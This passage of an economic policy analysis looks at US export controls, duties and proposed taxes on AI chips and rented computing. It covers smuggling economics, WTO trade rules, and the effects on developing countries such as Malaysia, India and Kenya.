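| US export licences | Chips for certain countries and buyers | No fee, but exporters bear compliance costs | No government; smugglers and resellers profit from scarcity | No | In force, revised 19 November |
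| Matching investment | Large chip purchases | The foreign buyer | The buyer, who owns the investment | No | Part of the UAE agreement; wider draft withdrawn in March |
| 25 percent charge on chips for China | H200s and MI325Xs passing through the US | The importer, who may pass it on | The US Treasury | No | In force, but Nvidia has stopped selling |
| US tariff on chips and servers | Hardware for American use | American importers | The US Treasury | No | Most uses exempt; broader tariff under discussion |
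| Chip access tied to safety rules | Chips for countries without such rules | Excluded countries go without | Nobody | No, but members match each other's rules | Proposal |

### Price or quantity

Weitzman argued in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that there is no general basis for economists' preference for charges over limits. Economists often prefer charges because they let the people who value a product most keep buying it. But a government that knew exactly what a restriction would cost and achieve could get the same result with either a charge or a limit, so the choice matters only when the government is uncertain about those effects.

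Suppose the United States charges $7,500 for each H200 and expects China to buy 400,000 a year, but demand is higher and Chinese companies buy 600,000. If each chip does $7,500 of harm to American security, the charge still works because it covers the harm from every sale. A limit of 400,000 would have blocked 200,000 worthwhile sales.

But suppose the harm jumps to $50,000 for each chip after the first 400,000, because China needs more than that for some military project. The extra 200,000 chips then do $10 billion of harm. They bring in $1.5 billion of duty and, at the earlier example's margin, at most $4.5 billion of profit for Nvidia, so a limit would have been much better.

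Weitzman's formula covers both cases:

advantage of a charge = V × (C − B) ÷ 2C²

For chip exports, V measures how wrong officials might be about the value of the sales they block. C is how quickly the value of each further lost sale rises as officials block more, and B is how quickly the danger from one more chip grows as more get through. A charge is better than a fixed quantity if C is larger than B, and worse if B is larger. The choice matters more when V is larger.

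One of Weitzman's examples of a steep benefit curve is the point at which a country's defences become just strong enough to stop an attack. AI chips may not have such a point. Models tend to improve with each doubling of computing power, so an extra 100,000 chips may matter more to a country with few than to one with a million. In that case, the first chips are the most dangerous, and a moderate limit could still allow most of the harm.

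A simpler security argument for a limit is that a government can raise a charge that turns out to be too low, but it can't recall chips that have already been exported. In Weitzman's model, officials can't correct a mistake for a while, and with exported chips that may mean years.

The American cap limits Nvidia's sales to China to half of what it ships for American use, so the limit rises with American demand. This makes sense if the aim is to stay ahead of China. But if the danger begins at some fixed amount of computing power, the cap will eventually let China buy that much.

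A charge can also be set for security reasons, and Alekseev and Lin (2025), in *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, work out how large it should be for goods with both military and civilian uses. In their illustration, about 20 cents of each dollar of American chips sold to China goes to the Chinese military, and about 10 cents returns to the United States inside electronics. A tax makes both more expensive. In simplified form:

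security part of the tax = (w × 0.20 − 0.10) ÷ e

Here *w* is how much the government values keeping a dollar of chips from the foreign military, compared with a dollar of consumption at home, and *e* is how readily buyers switch to other suppliers. If *w* is 5 and *e* is 4, the tax is 22.5 percent, close to the American charge. Raising *w* to 20 raises the tax to 97.5 percent. Alekseev and Lin point out that when the ideal tax is high, a ban may be better than free trade for a government that can choose only between the two. The US government is roughly in that position because the Constitution prohibits export taxes.

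### The smuggler's margin

Suppose a chip costs $30,000 where anyone can buy it and $60,000 in China under a ban. A smuggler can gain up to $30,000 per chip. Now suppose the government replaces the ban with a 25 percent charge and doesn't limit legal sales. A Chinese company can then buy the chip legally for $37,500 and has no reason to pay a smuggler more, so a smuggler can gain at most $7,500.

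A tight cap restores the scarcity premium. If legal sales met half the demand the ban had left unmet, and the price fell in proportion, the chip would sell for $48,750 on the grey market and the smuggler could gain $18,750.

Smugglers also have costs. If officials seize one chip in ten and it costs $3,000 to move each one, the expected profits are:

| Rule | Grey-market price | Most a smuggler can gain | Expected profit |
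|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | $60,000 | $30,000 | $21,000 |
| 25 percent charge, unlimited legal sales | $37,500 | $7,500 | $750 |
| 25 percent charge, cap that meets half the unmet demand | $48,750 | $18,750 | $10,875 |

Smuggling is barely profitable when legal sales are unlimited. Under the cap, the charge does nothing to discourage smuggling, because the grey-market price depends on how scarce the chips are. The charge only affects who gets part of the premium. A company with a licence pays $37,500 for a chip worth $48,750 and keeps the $11,250 difference. The government could collect that difference too by auctioning the licences, but the smuggler would still gain $18,750.

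If legal sales are unlimited, a 25 percent charge limits a smuggler's gain to the amount of the charge, because buyers can pay it and import the hardware legally. For a chip that normally sells for $30,000, that is $7,500, whatever the price would be under a ban. If that price were $120,000, replacing the ban with the charge would cut the smuggler's gain from $90,000 to $7,500. Critics of the American policy argue that the charge barely changes the incentive to smuggle because Chinese buyers will pay several times the normal price, but buyers have no reason to pay that much when they can buy legally without limit.

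The known premiums are also smaller than that. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists one batch of chips that cost about $50 million from the manufacturer and sold for $103 million, and another that cost $180 million and sold for $230 million. Those are markups of 106 and 28 percent, and Epoch AI suggests that 50 to 100 percent is common. At 28 percent, a smuggler gains about $8,300 on a $30,000 chip. A charge with unlimited sales would lower that only to $7,500, although smuggling at that margin was already hardly worth the risk.

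The critics are closer to the truth about the current policy. Washington caps sales and reviews each buyer, and Beijing has restricted imports. The policy also leaves out Nvidia's B200, which was the most sought-after chip on the Chinese grey market in 2025. A legal H200 competes with a smuggled B200, but not closely enough to remove the B200's premium.

Letting Chinese companies buy a weaker chip legally seems to reduce demand for smuggled ones. In the three months after the US blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into the country, according to a Financial Times investigation that Epoch AI cites. When the US lifted the block, grey-market demand appeared to fall. Beijing then discouraged companies from buying the H20, so the episode provides little evidence.

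### Counting smuggled chips

Epoch AI combined two counts, one from each end of the trade, to estimate that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025.

Epoch AI's count at the export end starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors or journalists say left legal supply chains. About half are from one case, in which American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. Epoch AI lowers the total to account for false allegations and chips that may never have arrived, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and reporters find roughly a quarter of all smuggling. The result is about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

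Epoch AI also estimates smuggling from the number of sellers in China, multiplied by the number of chips each one handles. For 2024, it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and adds some chips for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This method gives an estimate of 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The estimate of how many chips were smuggled depends most on the detection rate, which is mostly a guess based partly on how often tax evaders and corporate fraudsters get caught. If 200,000 of the allegedly smuggled chips reached China, a detection rate of 80 percent would imply 250,000 smuggled chips in total, while a rate of 10 percent would imply 2 million.

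Other estimates are similar, but they aren't independent. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers gave their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and card listings 400, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS called these data patchy and likely unreliable. Its central estimate for 2024 was 140,000 chips, with a range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later extended the CNAS figure to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI also took part of its seller count from CNAS.

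All this evidence supports the claim that smuggling is large, and even the low end of Epoch AI's range would be a big data-centre fleet. It is much weaker evidence of how a border charge would have changed smuggling. Smuggling rose from 2024 to 2025 as controls tightened, but demand for AI chips was rising everywhere, so the tighter controls may not explain the increase.

### Buying from someone else

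A company that can't buy an American product may find a legal substitute in another country. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, measures how often this happened after the United States tightened its export controls in four rounds between 2020 and 2023. It uses data on monthly exports of 32 types of product, including chips and the machines that make them, from the United States and six other suppliers.

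The study compared exports of controlled products to China, before and after each round of controls, with exports of the same products to other countries and with exports of uncontrolled semiconductor products to China. The first comparison removes the effect of a worldwide boom in chips, and the second removes the effect of a general fall in trade with China.

| Exports to China | Change after the controls |
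|---|---|
| American chips | Down 22 to 36 percent |
| American chipmaking machines | No clear change |
| Machines from the other six suppliers together | Up 66 percent |
| Machines from the EU | Up 139 percent |
| Machines from Singapore | Up 94 percent |
| Machines from Japan | Up 65 percent |
| Machines from Taiwan | Down 38 percent |

The 66 percent rise was worth about $11.5 billion a year. Taiwan's chip exports also fell, by 26 percent, which Bonnet and colleagues attribute to its close ties with American chip companies.

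They also converted the controls into the export tax that would have had the same effect:

equivalent tax = percentage fall in exports ÷ trade elasticity

The elasticity is the percentage by which exports fall for each 1 percent rise in price. With a standard value of 5, a tax of 4.3 to 7.2 percent would have caused the same fall in American chip exports, and a subsidy of 4.5 to 13.2 percent would have caused the same rise in other countries' machine exports.

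The export controls' estimated effect, equivalent to a tax of 4 to 7 percent, is much smaller than smugglers' markups of 50 to 100 percent because trade statistics group restricted AI chips with ordinary chips for cars and washing machines, which China could still buy. For an H100, the controls were far harsher than a 7 percent tax.

The machine figures may also overstate the diversion. China was building new chip factories anyway, and its companies had reason to stock up before the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls in 2023. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for changes in demand across broader groups of products, the 66 percent rise shrank to about 37 percent. That is still a large increase, and the machines help China make chips that US export controls stop it from buying.

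A charge would divert trade in the same way, though usually less than a ban would. The amount diverted depends on what alternatives buyers have. Chinese chipmakers could turn to Dutch and Japanese machines, but nobody outside the United States offers a close substitute for Nvidia's best chips in large numbers. Alekseev and Lin find that American export policy becomes much more powerful when other Western countries adopt it too, and that reshipping through third countries halves the effect of trade policy.

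Keeping allies together on export controls is difficult. From 1949 to 1994 the United States, Japan and most NATO members ran CoCom, a joint system for keeping sensitive technology from the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a history of its failures, describes how enforcement weakened as the list of restricted goods grew. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union machine tools that helped make its submarines quieter. China buys far more from America's allies than the Soviet Union ever did, so they have more to lose by refusing to sell to it.

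### Renting around both

A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia avoids both the licence for exports to China and the 25 percent duty, because the chips don't enter China. Epoch AI leaves such rentals out of its smuggling estimates because American rules generally permitted them as of April 2026.

If an H200 runs for 21,000 hours over its life, a $7,500 duty adds about 36 cents to the cost of each hour. Someone who rents the chip abroad avoids that charge. Renting becomes more attractive as a government raises the duty or allows fewer chips.

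The November US rule closed part of this route, but a customer can stay under its threshold of about 760 H100s by renting 700 from each of several unrelated operators. An hourly charge would close that gap, because splitting the order wouldn't change the bill. But the charge would still let a determined buyer rent as much as it could afford, and it would depend as much as the rule does on operators knowing who their customers are.

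Rental has one security advantage over hardware already in China, because an operator can cut off a customer it no longer trusts. Closing the rental route will probably also raise the price of smuggled chips, as companies that lose their rented computing look for hardware instead.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends adding controls on who can use powerful models through the cloud and at what scale. It also argues that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have got around shortages by making their models more efficient. Developers need no licence and pay no duty to use a better algorithm, though they are still better off if they also have the chips.

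### When refusing costs money

A government that collects a 25 percent charge gives up $7,500 each time it refuses the sale of a $30,000 chip, while one that simply bans sales gives up little revenue directly. Companies sought but did not get approval to sell China roughly 2.5 million chips. The charge would have raised up to about $19 billion if China had bought them all and every chip had been subject to it.

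Weitzman warned that if an executive agency sets prices while the legislature sets quantities, prices will be more flexible but may carry "more danger of caving in to special interest groups". Chip sales come close to this case, since the President can change the duty by proclamation and Nvidia's chief executive personally bargained over the earlier 15 percent payment.

CNAS (2025) warns that such fees may lead other governments to conclude that American security is for sale. It recommends stating which controls are not negotiable. An ally that gave up its own sales to China at Washington's request would reasonably object if American companies could make those sales by paying a fee.

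The revenue has probably had little influence so far. The duty raised perhaps $600 million in Nvidia's third quarter, while the federal government collects about $5 trillion a year. Nvidia's profit on each chip is up to three times the duty, so the company has a much stronger interest in the sales than the Treasury does, and it would also lobby for them under a ban. The risk would be greater if a charge raised tens of billions of dollars or paid for a popular programme.

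### Charges on imports in trade law

The main treaty on trade in goods is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, or GATT, which the World Trade Organization (WTO) administers. Four of its rules matter for import charges:

- Article I requires a country to treat all WTO members' goods alike.
- Article II forbids tariffs above the maximum rates that the country has promised.
- Article II:2(a) allows a border charge equal to an internal tax on the same kind of product.
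- Article III forbids taxing imports more heavily than similar domestic goods.

For most computing hardware, the promised maximum tariff is zero. Under the Information Technology Agreement of 1996, the United States, the EU, Taiwan and others agreed to drop tariffs on computers, chips and many related products, and China joined later. A 25 percent US duty on servers would therefore break the US commitment unless an exception applies. Article II:2(a) allows a government to impose a charge on imports that matches a domestic tax. If a government taxed every chip sold at home at $3,000, it could also collect $3,000 on each imported chip despite the zero tariff.

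Magnaghi explains in *The CBAM Regulation and US BCA proposals* that WTO judges tell a border charge from an internal tax by the event that makes the payment due. A payment due because a chip has entered the country is a border charge, while one due because the chip is running in a data centre is an internal tax, even if every chip in the country is imported. An hourly compute tax would therefore fall under Article III and would be lawful as long as it taxed foreign chips no more than domestic ones.

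Credits for foreign taxes are harder to defend. If Taiwan taxes chips and South Korea doesn't, a border charge that deducts the foreign tax would be lower for a Taiwanese chip than for an identical Korean one, which looks like the discrimination that Article I forbids. Magnaghi argues that the EU's carbon charge has this kind of problem in its credits, country exemptions and emissions calculations, and so needs an exception.

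Article XX provides exceptions for measures that protect life and health or conserve exhaustible natural resources, among other aims. A country relying on an exception must not discriminate arbitrarily or use the measure as disguised trade protection. A compute charge based on the emissions from data centres might qualify. So might one based on the dangers of AI, if the country could show a real threat to life. A charge meant to raise revenue or protect jobs would not, because Article XX has no exception for either.

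American plans fit these rules less well. The draft Section 301 tariffs would set different rates for different countries, and Taiwanese companies that build American factories would get duty-free quotas that other countries' companies wouldn't. The United States wants to change the equal-treatment rule, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

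### Limits on exports and the security exception

Article XI of the GATT forbids most bans, quotas and licences on exports but allows export taxes. The US Constitution forbids export taxes but lets the government restrict exports in those other ways. Collecting the charge on chips bound for China as an import duty may satisfy the Constitution, but it conflicts with the US promise to charge no tariffs on chips. A charge openly collected as an export tax would have been easier to defend at the WTO.

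The trade economist Bown warned that American export controls could clash more often with the WTO's limits on export restrictions. The United States relies on Article XXI, under which a country may take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The listed circumstances include war, other emergencies in international relations, and trade in goods meant directly or indirectly to supply a military.

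Chips don't fit neatly into the last of these, because most have civilian buyers. *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT* argues that considering the purpose of the trade should help guard against governments invoking security in bad faith. It also finds the standard of proof unclear. If the United States refuses to sell chips to a Chinese carmaker, it may be unable to show that any would reach the army, and China can't easily rule that out.

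A charge is harder to defend on security grounds than a ban. If the United States allows a chip to be sold once an extra $7,500 is paid, it is hard to argue that stopping the sale is essential. The government could answer that it screens each buyer and caps the total, but then the licence and the cap protect security, and the duty needs some other justification.

A country can lose a WTO case without changing its policy. In December 2022, a WTO panel rejected the United States' national security defence of its steel tariffs. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few judges to hear cases since 2019 because Washington has blocked new appointments. China can still retaliate on its own, and a ruling in its favour might help it persuade other countries that its retaliation was justified.

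### Duties on rented computing and AI answers

Rented chip time and AI answers are probably services, which GATT doesn't cover. The WTO's agreement on services lets each member choose which sectors to open to foreign companies on equal terms, so the same charge could be lawful for one member to impose but violate another member's commitments.

In *Tariffs by Another Name*, Cole proposes an economic test for such taxes, which is that a foreign supplier should bear no heavier burden than a domestic one. A compute tax with a matching border charge does well on this test, especially if it credits tax already paid abroad. Cole thinks Europe's digital services taxes do poorly because they apply to revenue rather than profit and only to companies above a certain worldwide size. Cole also criticises a United Nations tax convention, due in 2027, that could let countries tax services from companies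 with no staff or offices there. The convention would help a government that wanted to tax foreign data centres.

Until this year, another rule stood in the way of a duty on imported computing. From 1998, WTO members regularly renewed a promise not to put customs duties on electronic transmissions, as IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026) recounts. At a conference in Cameroon in March 2026, they failed to agree on how long to extend it, and the chair said they had run out of time, Bloomberg Law's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026) reported. The promise expired, and Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reported that the council's October meeting ended without a decision to revive it.

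WTO members never agreed on what their moratorium on tariffs on electronic transmissions covered. The consultancy PwC lists cloud services among the transmissions, which would include rented chips. But the World Trade Institute's *WTO Moratorium for Tariffs on Electronic Transmissions from Nostalgia to Pragmatism* (2026) notes that only some interpretations cover the content of a transmission as well as the act of sending it. If the moratorium covered only the sending, a duty on an AI's answer was always lawful.

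Some governments have made replacement promises. The Nation Thailand reported that after talks with Brazil deadlocked, the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and 15 others agreed not to charge one another such duties from 8 May, for an unspecified period. A separate e-commerce agreement has 67 participants, but other WTO members have blocked its recognition as a WTO agreement. In October the United States and the EU were still arguing over whether the WTO's director-general had the authority to act as its official keeper, according to Trade β Blog.

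If a country outside these pacts can find out how many AI answers its residents buy from abroad, it can now charge customs duties on them without breaking the old promise not to. It could already tax them through value-added tax or a token tax, because the promise didn't cover taxes that local companies also pay.

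## Effects on developing countries

Most developing countries buy their AI computing from abroad, so a duty on it would fall mainly on their own companies and consumers. They also have little influence over the American licences and tariffs that affect what they can buy. The effects differ considerably between countries that sell computing to foreigners, such as Malaysia, and the much larger number that only rent it.

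### Where the chips are

The first world map of AI chips for rent came from Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*. In October 2023 they searched the websites and customer interfaces of six cloud providers, three American and three Chinese. They listed every cloud region, which is a group of linked data centres that customers choose by location, and noted which of five Nvidia chips each one offered. Then they sorted countries by the best chip they found:

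| Group | Best chip for rent | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Compute North | A100 or H100, suitable for training models | 17, including the US, China and India |
| Compute South | V100, a 2017 chip better suited to running finished models | 13, including Brazil, Malaysia and South Africa |
| Compute Desert | None | All the others, including Kenya |

Only the United States and the Netherlands offered the H100, then Nvidia's newest chip. Taiwan, which makes almost every leading AI chip, belonged to the Compute South because its one cloud region rented out only V100s.

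The map counts regions rather than chips, so a region with 50 A100s looks the same as one with 50,000. It also leaves out private clusters and the chips Google designs for itself. Cloud companies keep their chip counts secret, but the experts Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed generally agreed that American regions had more of any given chip. A full count would probably be even more unequal.

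A newer Oxford census, described in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, added three European providers and found AI chips in 132 cloud regions across 33 countries. South Africa was the only African country with any, and Brazil the only South American one. The 2023 map had also found V100 chips in Argentina, Chile and Peru, so either the providers retired them or the researchers changed what they counted. The United States had 67 percent of the electrical capacity of the AI data centres identified in 2024, and *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) projects that this share will reach 73 percent in 2030.

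Chips are concentrated partly because distance hardly matters for training. A developer in Lagos can send a training job to Virginia and lose little performance, so cloud companies put their best chips in a few large sites. Distance matters more when people use the finished model, because delays make services such as voice assistants frustrating. A poor country can therefore manage without training chips more easily than without any chips.

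### Who bears the cost

If the United States taxed compute at the earlier example's 30 cents an hour and gave no refund on exports, a Kenyan company renting a million chip-hours in Virginia could pay up to $300,000 more, and the US Treasury would keep the money. A broad American tariff on servers could also raise the company's rental price. If the tariff raised the cost of a data centre by 15.6 percent, as the trade group CCIA estimates, a chip-hour that now costs $3 could cost up to $3.47. But the tariff wouldn't apply to chips shipped directly from Taiwan to Africa, and it might make those chips cheaper by discouraging American buyers.

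Export licensing delays even the purchases that officials approve. Suppose a company in São Paulo waits six months for a $30,000 chip that will be obsolete four years from now. It loses an eighth of the chip's useful life, worth $3,750 if the price hasn't fallen during the wait. The delay then costs the company as much as a 12.5 percent tax would, but raises no government revenue.

**Tax revenue.** Kenya collects none of the American compute tax on the hours its companies rent. If the United States refunded the tax on exports and Kenya charged 30 cents an hour itself, the Kenyan company would still pay $300,000, but Kenya would receive it. A country that hosts data centres could lose more revenue, because it can't tax data centres that investors cancel.

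American licences favour American operators over local ones, and investment conditions favour buyers with spare money. Under the draft US rule of 2026, the US government would have considered matching investment only for purchases above 200,000 chips, about 13 times the number in all of Africa, but the monitoring conditions would have applied even to installations of fewer than 1,000 chips.

| Effect | Main cause | Who bears the cost | Status in December 2026 |
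|---|---|---|---|
| Dearer rented computing | US compute tax without refunds, or a US server tariff | Foreign customers and cloud companies | Under discussion |
| Longer waits | US export licences | Local data centres and their customers | In force for Brazil, Malaysia and others |
| Lost tax revenue | Taxes collected where the chips run | Governments of countries that rent | Proposed |
| Fewer local data centres | US limits on renting to Chinese companies | Operators, lenders and workers | In force since 19 November |

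### Malaysia

Malaysia has attracted nearly US$100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021 (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Data centres and cloud computing made up 35 percent, or about US$30 billion, of the investment the government approved in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026).

Much of the demand comes from Chinese companies that can't import the best chips. The November rule threatens that business and also requires Malaysian companies to get licences for their own chips. The damage began before the government published the rule. Bankers said about half of the financing deals for upcoming projects had stopped (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for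 allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China, and six related companies, three of them listed in Malaysia.

The Malaysian government has mostly cooperated. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to comply with the American rule, and his ministry said Malaysia would not be "a channel to circumvent export controls". AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that Johari is also considering a law to monitor how data centres use their chips. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Malaysia has asked Washington which licences its operators need and which services they can still provide to third parties. Malaysia would pay for much of this enforcement, though the rule protects American security.

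Some of the threatened data-centre boom might not have happened anyway. Johari puts the combined maximum power demand of the country's 117 data centres at 23,500 megawatts, which is more than all the AI data-centre capacity identified in the world in 2024. Most of the country's total is probably planned rather than running, and not all of it is for AI. A former project manager told Mustaffa that operators may sign up for far more electricity than they need, to fix the price, with half of it reserved for Chinese clients. The manager also thought that up to half of the capacity signed for in South-East Asia might not be built. Data centres that serve social media and online shops are safer, because the American rule exempts recommendation systems.

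A charge would have hurt Malaysia less than a licence requirement. A data centre that rents 10,000 chips to a Chinese company at $3 an hour each, with the chips busy 60 percent of the time, would take in about $158 million a year. An American charge of 36 cents an hour, equal to the $7,500 duty spread over a chip's life, would take about $19 million of that. Under a licence requirement, an operator that can't get a licence loses the customer. But the charge would also let the Chinese company keep using the chips, which the United States wants to prevent.

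### India

Biden's AI Diffusion Rule would have given India the same basic cap as Poland, about 50,000 H100 GPUs (Nvidia's AI chips) over three years. Because the cap ignored population, larger countries would have been allowed fewer chips per person. India, with about 1.4 billion people, would have been allowed one chip for every 28,000 people, compared with one for every 750 in Poland. The cap would hardly have mattered to most of Africa, which has only about 15,000 GPUs in total, according to *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026).

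The Indian government's IndiaAI Mission had about 38,000 GPUs by late 2025, which startups and researchers could rent at a subsidised price of about 65 rupees (75 US cents) an hour. If these had all been H100s bought under the cap, the programme would have used three-quarters of it, leaving private Indian companies to compete for the rest. Indians could still have rented chips from American cloud companies, which had separate limits.

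The US government never enforced the cap, and as of December 2026 Indian companies generally need no licence. But a company deciding in 2025 whether to build a data centre for 100,000 chips couldn't be sure that a later rule would let it obtain that many.

India could also help its own data centres by charging for computing that Indian companies rent abroad. The subsidy seems a better choice, because it helps Indian operators and their customers at the taxpayer's expense, while a border charge would help the operators by making their customers pay more.

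### Kenya

The major cloud providers had no AI chips for rent in Kenya in either Oxford census. African companies and researchers have had to rely on data centres abroad, usually in Europe or the United States, according to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026), which draws on work by CIPIT, a research centre in Nairobi. Africa has more than 140 large data centres, most of them in Nigeria, South Africa, Egypt and Kenya, but a data centre that stores files or handles payments may have no AI chips.

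American export licences matter less to a company that rents computing power in Ireland or Virginia than to one that imports chips into Malaysia. The price, including any tax the host country adds, matters more to the company that rents.

Kenya might one day sell computing too. Its electricity is unusually clean. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* estimates that a cluster of 1,024 GPUs would emit 1,964 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in Kenya and 14,330 tonnes in Bangladesh. The paper also lists a $1 billion geothermal data centre under development in Kenya, backed by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42.

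If the EU extended its carbon charge to imported computing with no free allowances, the Kenyan cluster would owe about €162,000 a year and the Bangladeshi cluster €1.18 million, at the third-quarter price of €82.32 a tonne. If the chips ran all year, that would be about 2 cents per chip-hour in Kenya and 13 cents in Bangladesh. A flat charge per chip-hour would be the same in both countries, so Kenya has a reason to prefer a charge on emissions.

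### How the carbon charge affects poorer exporters

CBAM has charged importers only since January 2026, so most of the evidence on poorer countries comes from models. Clausing, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Effects of Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanisms*, built one from data on 153 aluminium smelters and 892 steel mills. Each plant decides how much to produce and whether to sell in Europe, depending on what it would earn after paying for carbon. They simulated a carbon price of $100 a tonne in the EU and UK, with and without a border charge:

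| Effect on the rest of the world | No border charge | With border charge |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | Gain $12.0 billion | Gain $9.1 billion |
| Consumers | Lose $11.0 billion | Lose $8.2 billion |
| Total | Gain $1.0 billion | Gain $0.9 billion |

Foreign producers gain in both cases because the carbon price makes their European rivals more expensive. The border charge removes about a quarter of that gain. Plants with high emissions then sell more of their metal outside Europe, which lowers prices for consumers there.

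In Clausing and colleagues' model, the border charge reduces producers' gains by nearly the same proportion in poorer countries as in richer ones. They explain this with plant data showing that poorer countries don't systematically emit more carbon per tonne of metal. This answers a common objection to CBAM, but India accounts for about two-thirds of the steel and more than three-quarters of the aluminium in their lower-income group, so the result largely reflects India and could hide a serious loss in a small country. The model also uses estimates of each plant's emissions, but the EU applies marked-up default values to exporters without verified records.

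Mozambique shows what an average can hide. Aluminium made up about 17 percent of its exports in 2022, and three-quarters of the aluminium went to the EU and UK. All of the country's new aluminium comes from one smelter, Mozal, which imports electricity from South Africa, where a lot of coal is burned. Clausing and colleagues first describe Mozambique's aluminium as largely hydropowered, which would give it an advantage under CBAM, but they explain in an appendix that the dams are in the north and have no grid connection to the smelter in the south.

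Whether Mozal counts as clean therefore depends on whether the EU charges for emissions from electricity. The rules in place when charging began cover these emissions for cement and fertilisers but not for aluminium or steel. Worldwide, electricity causes about three-quarters of aluminium's emissions. At the third-quarter certificate price, the average smelter's direct emissions would cost about €190 per tonne of new aluminium, before any discount for free allowances. Charging for its electricity emissions would add about €610. However, Mozal's main owner, South32, announced in December 2025 that it would stop production at Mozal in March 2026 because it had failed to secure affordable power.

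Kulesza (2025) collects estimates for other countries in *EU CBAM in 2025*, a review for the think tank ODI. A World Bank index ranks Zimbabwe, Ukraine, Georgia, Mozambique and India as the most exposed. An OECD study projects losses in India, Tunisia and South Africa but a gain in Turkey, which makes much of its steel from scrap. The campaign group Sandbag puts the total net cost to the EU's trading partners at under €1 billion even in 2034. That total is small globally, but the effect could still be severe in a town that depends on one steel mill.

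Besides objecting to the cost, governments of poorer countries argue that CBAM protects European industry, ignores climate policies other than carbon prices, and applies equally to countries that did little to cause climate change. India, Brazil and China have been among the most vocal critics. Kulesza cites an analysis of 32 countries in which 24 adopted policies in response to CBAM and 22 expressed opposition, so at least 14 did both. But a local carbon price may do little to reduce the European charge. South Africa's was about $10 a tonne in 2024, which would leave most of the charge still to pay.

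### Sellers of steel, buyers of compute

Most poor countries buy computing rather than sell it. Mozambique sold aluminium to Europe but has hardly any computing to sell, so a European charge on imported computing would cost it almost nothing directly, and might even help. In Clausing's model, consumers outside Europe lost less when there was a border charge, because goods that would have gone to Europe became cheaper elsewhere. Similarly, if Europeans rented fewer chips in Malaysia, operators there might offer lower prices to customers in Jakarta or Nairobi.

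Countries that hope to attract data centres have more reason to worry. If rich countries taxed compute without a border charge, some data centres would move to countries such as Malaysia and perhaps Kenya. A border charge would remove much of that opportunity, although the host country could collect a matching tax itself.

Under the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), a foreign steel mill can reduce the charge on its exports by installing a cleaner furnace. Efficient chips and software can similarly reduce the hours of computing a company needs, but under a flat tax, a Kenyan company that still has to rent a million hours can't lower the tax on each one. CBAM also lets any foreign steelmaker sell in Europe if its customer pays the charge, whereas if the United States refuses to license a chip sale to a buyer in Kuala Lumpur, the buyer can't get the chips by paying more.

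### Exemptions and returned revenue

Egypt and India have asked for exemptions from CBAM, and India has had little success. At an ODI meeting in Brussels in April 2025, officials from exporting countries said that CBAM's exemption for small importers mainly helped European companies. They were more pleased with the option of using default values, because some countries cannot measure emissions, though this option will be expensive for many of them.

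An exemption for compute would need a cap so that it didn't attract companies avoiding the tax. If 50 poor countries could each run 1,024 H100s tax-free, each country would save up to $2.7 million a year at a tax rate of 30 cents per chip-hour. Together they would have about 51,000 chips, or 0.3 percent of the world's stock, so the exemption would do little to encourage leakage.

This would not help a Kenyan company that rents chips in Virginia. The company would need the United States to refund the tax on computing sold to Kenya.

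If the United States kept the tax, it could return the money to poor countries. Even a small share of the revenue from border measures would be large by African standards. The American duty on Nvidia's sales to China may have raised up to $600 million in one quarter. That would buy 20,000 chips at $30,000 each, more than Africa has, though power and buildings would cost extra. But no plan to spend the money this way exists, and a later government could end one. Sharing the money by population would do more for the Compute Desert than giving each country back what its companies had paid, because most of those refunds would go to the countries that already rented the most computing.

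Collecting the tax where people use AI avoids this dependence on another government. *Position* makes this argument for token taxes, which would give countries in the Compute South revenue even when the models run elsewhere. Kenya already charges 16 percent value-added tax on digital services from abroad. If Kenyan consumers spent $50 million a year on AI before tax, the existing tax would raise $8 million a year. Kenyans would probably pay most of it, so it would be a way to fund public services rather than a transfer from rich countries.

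### Shared clusters and Chinese chips

African governments have focused more on getting computing capacity than on taxing it. The African Union's AI strategy favours shared regional infrastructure over 55 separate national systems, according to *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*. The Kigali Declaration, which 49 countries endorsed in April 2025, provides for a $60 billion Africa AI Fund. A smaller project is a $700 million partnership between Nvidia and the African company Cassava Technologies to build AI data centres in five countries.

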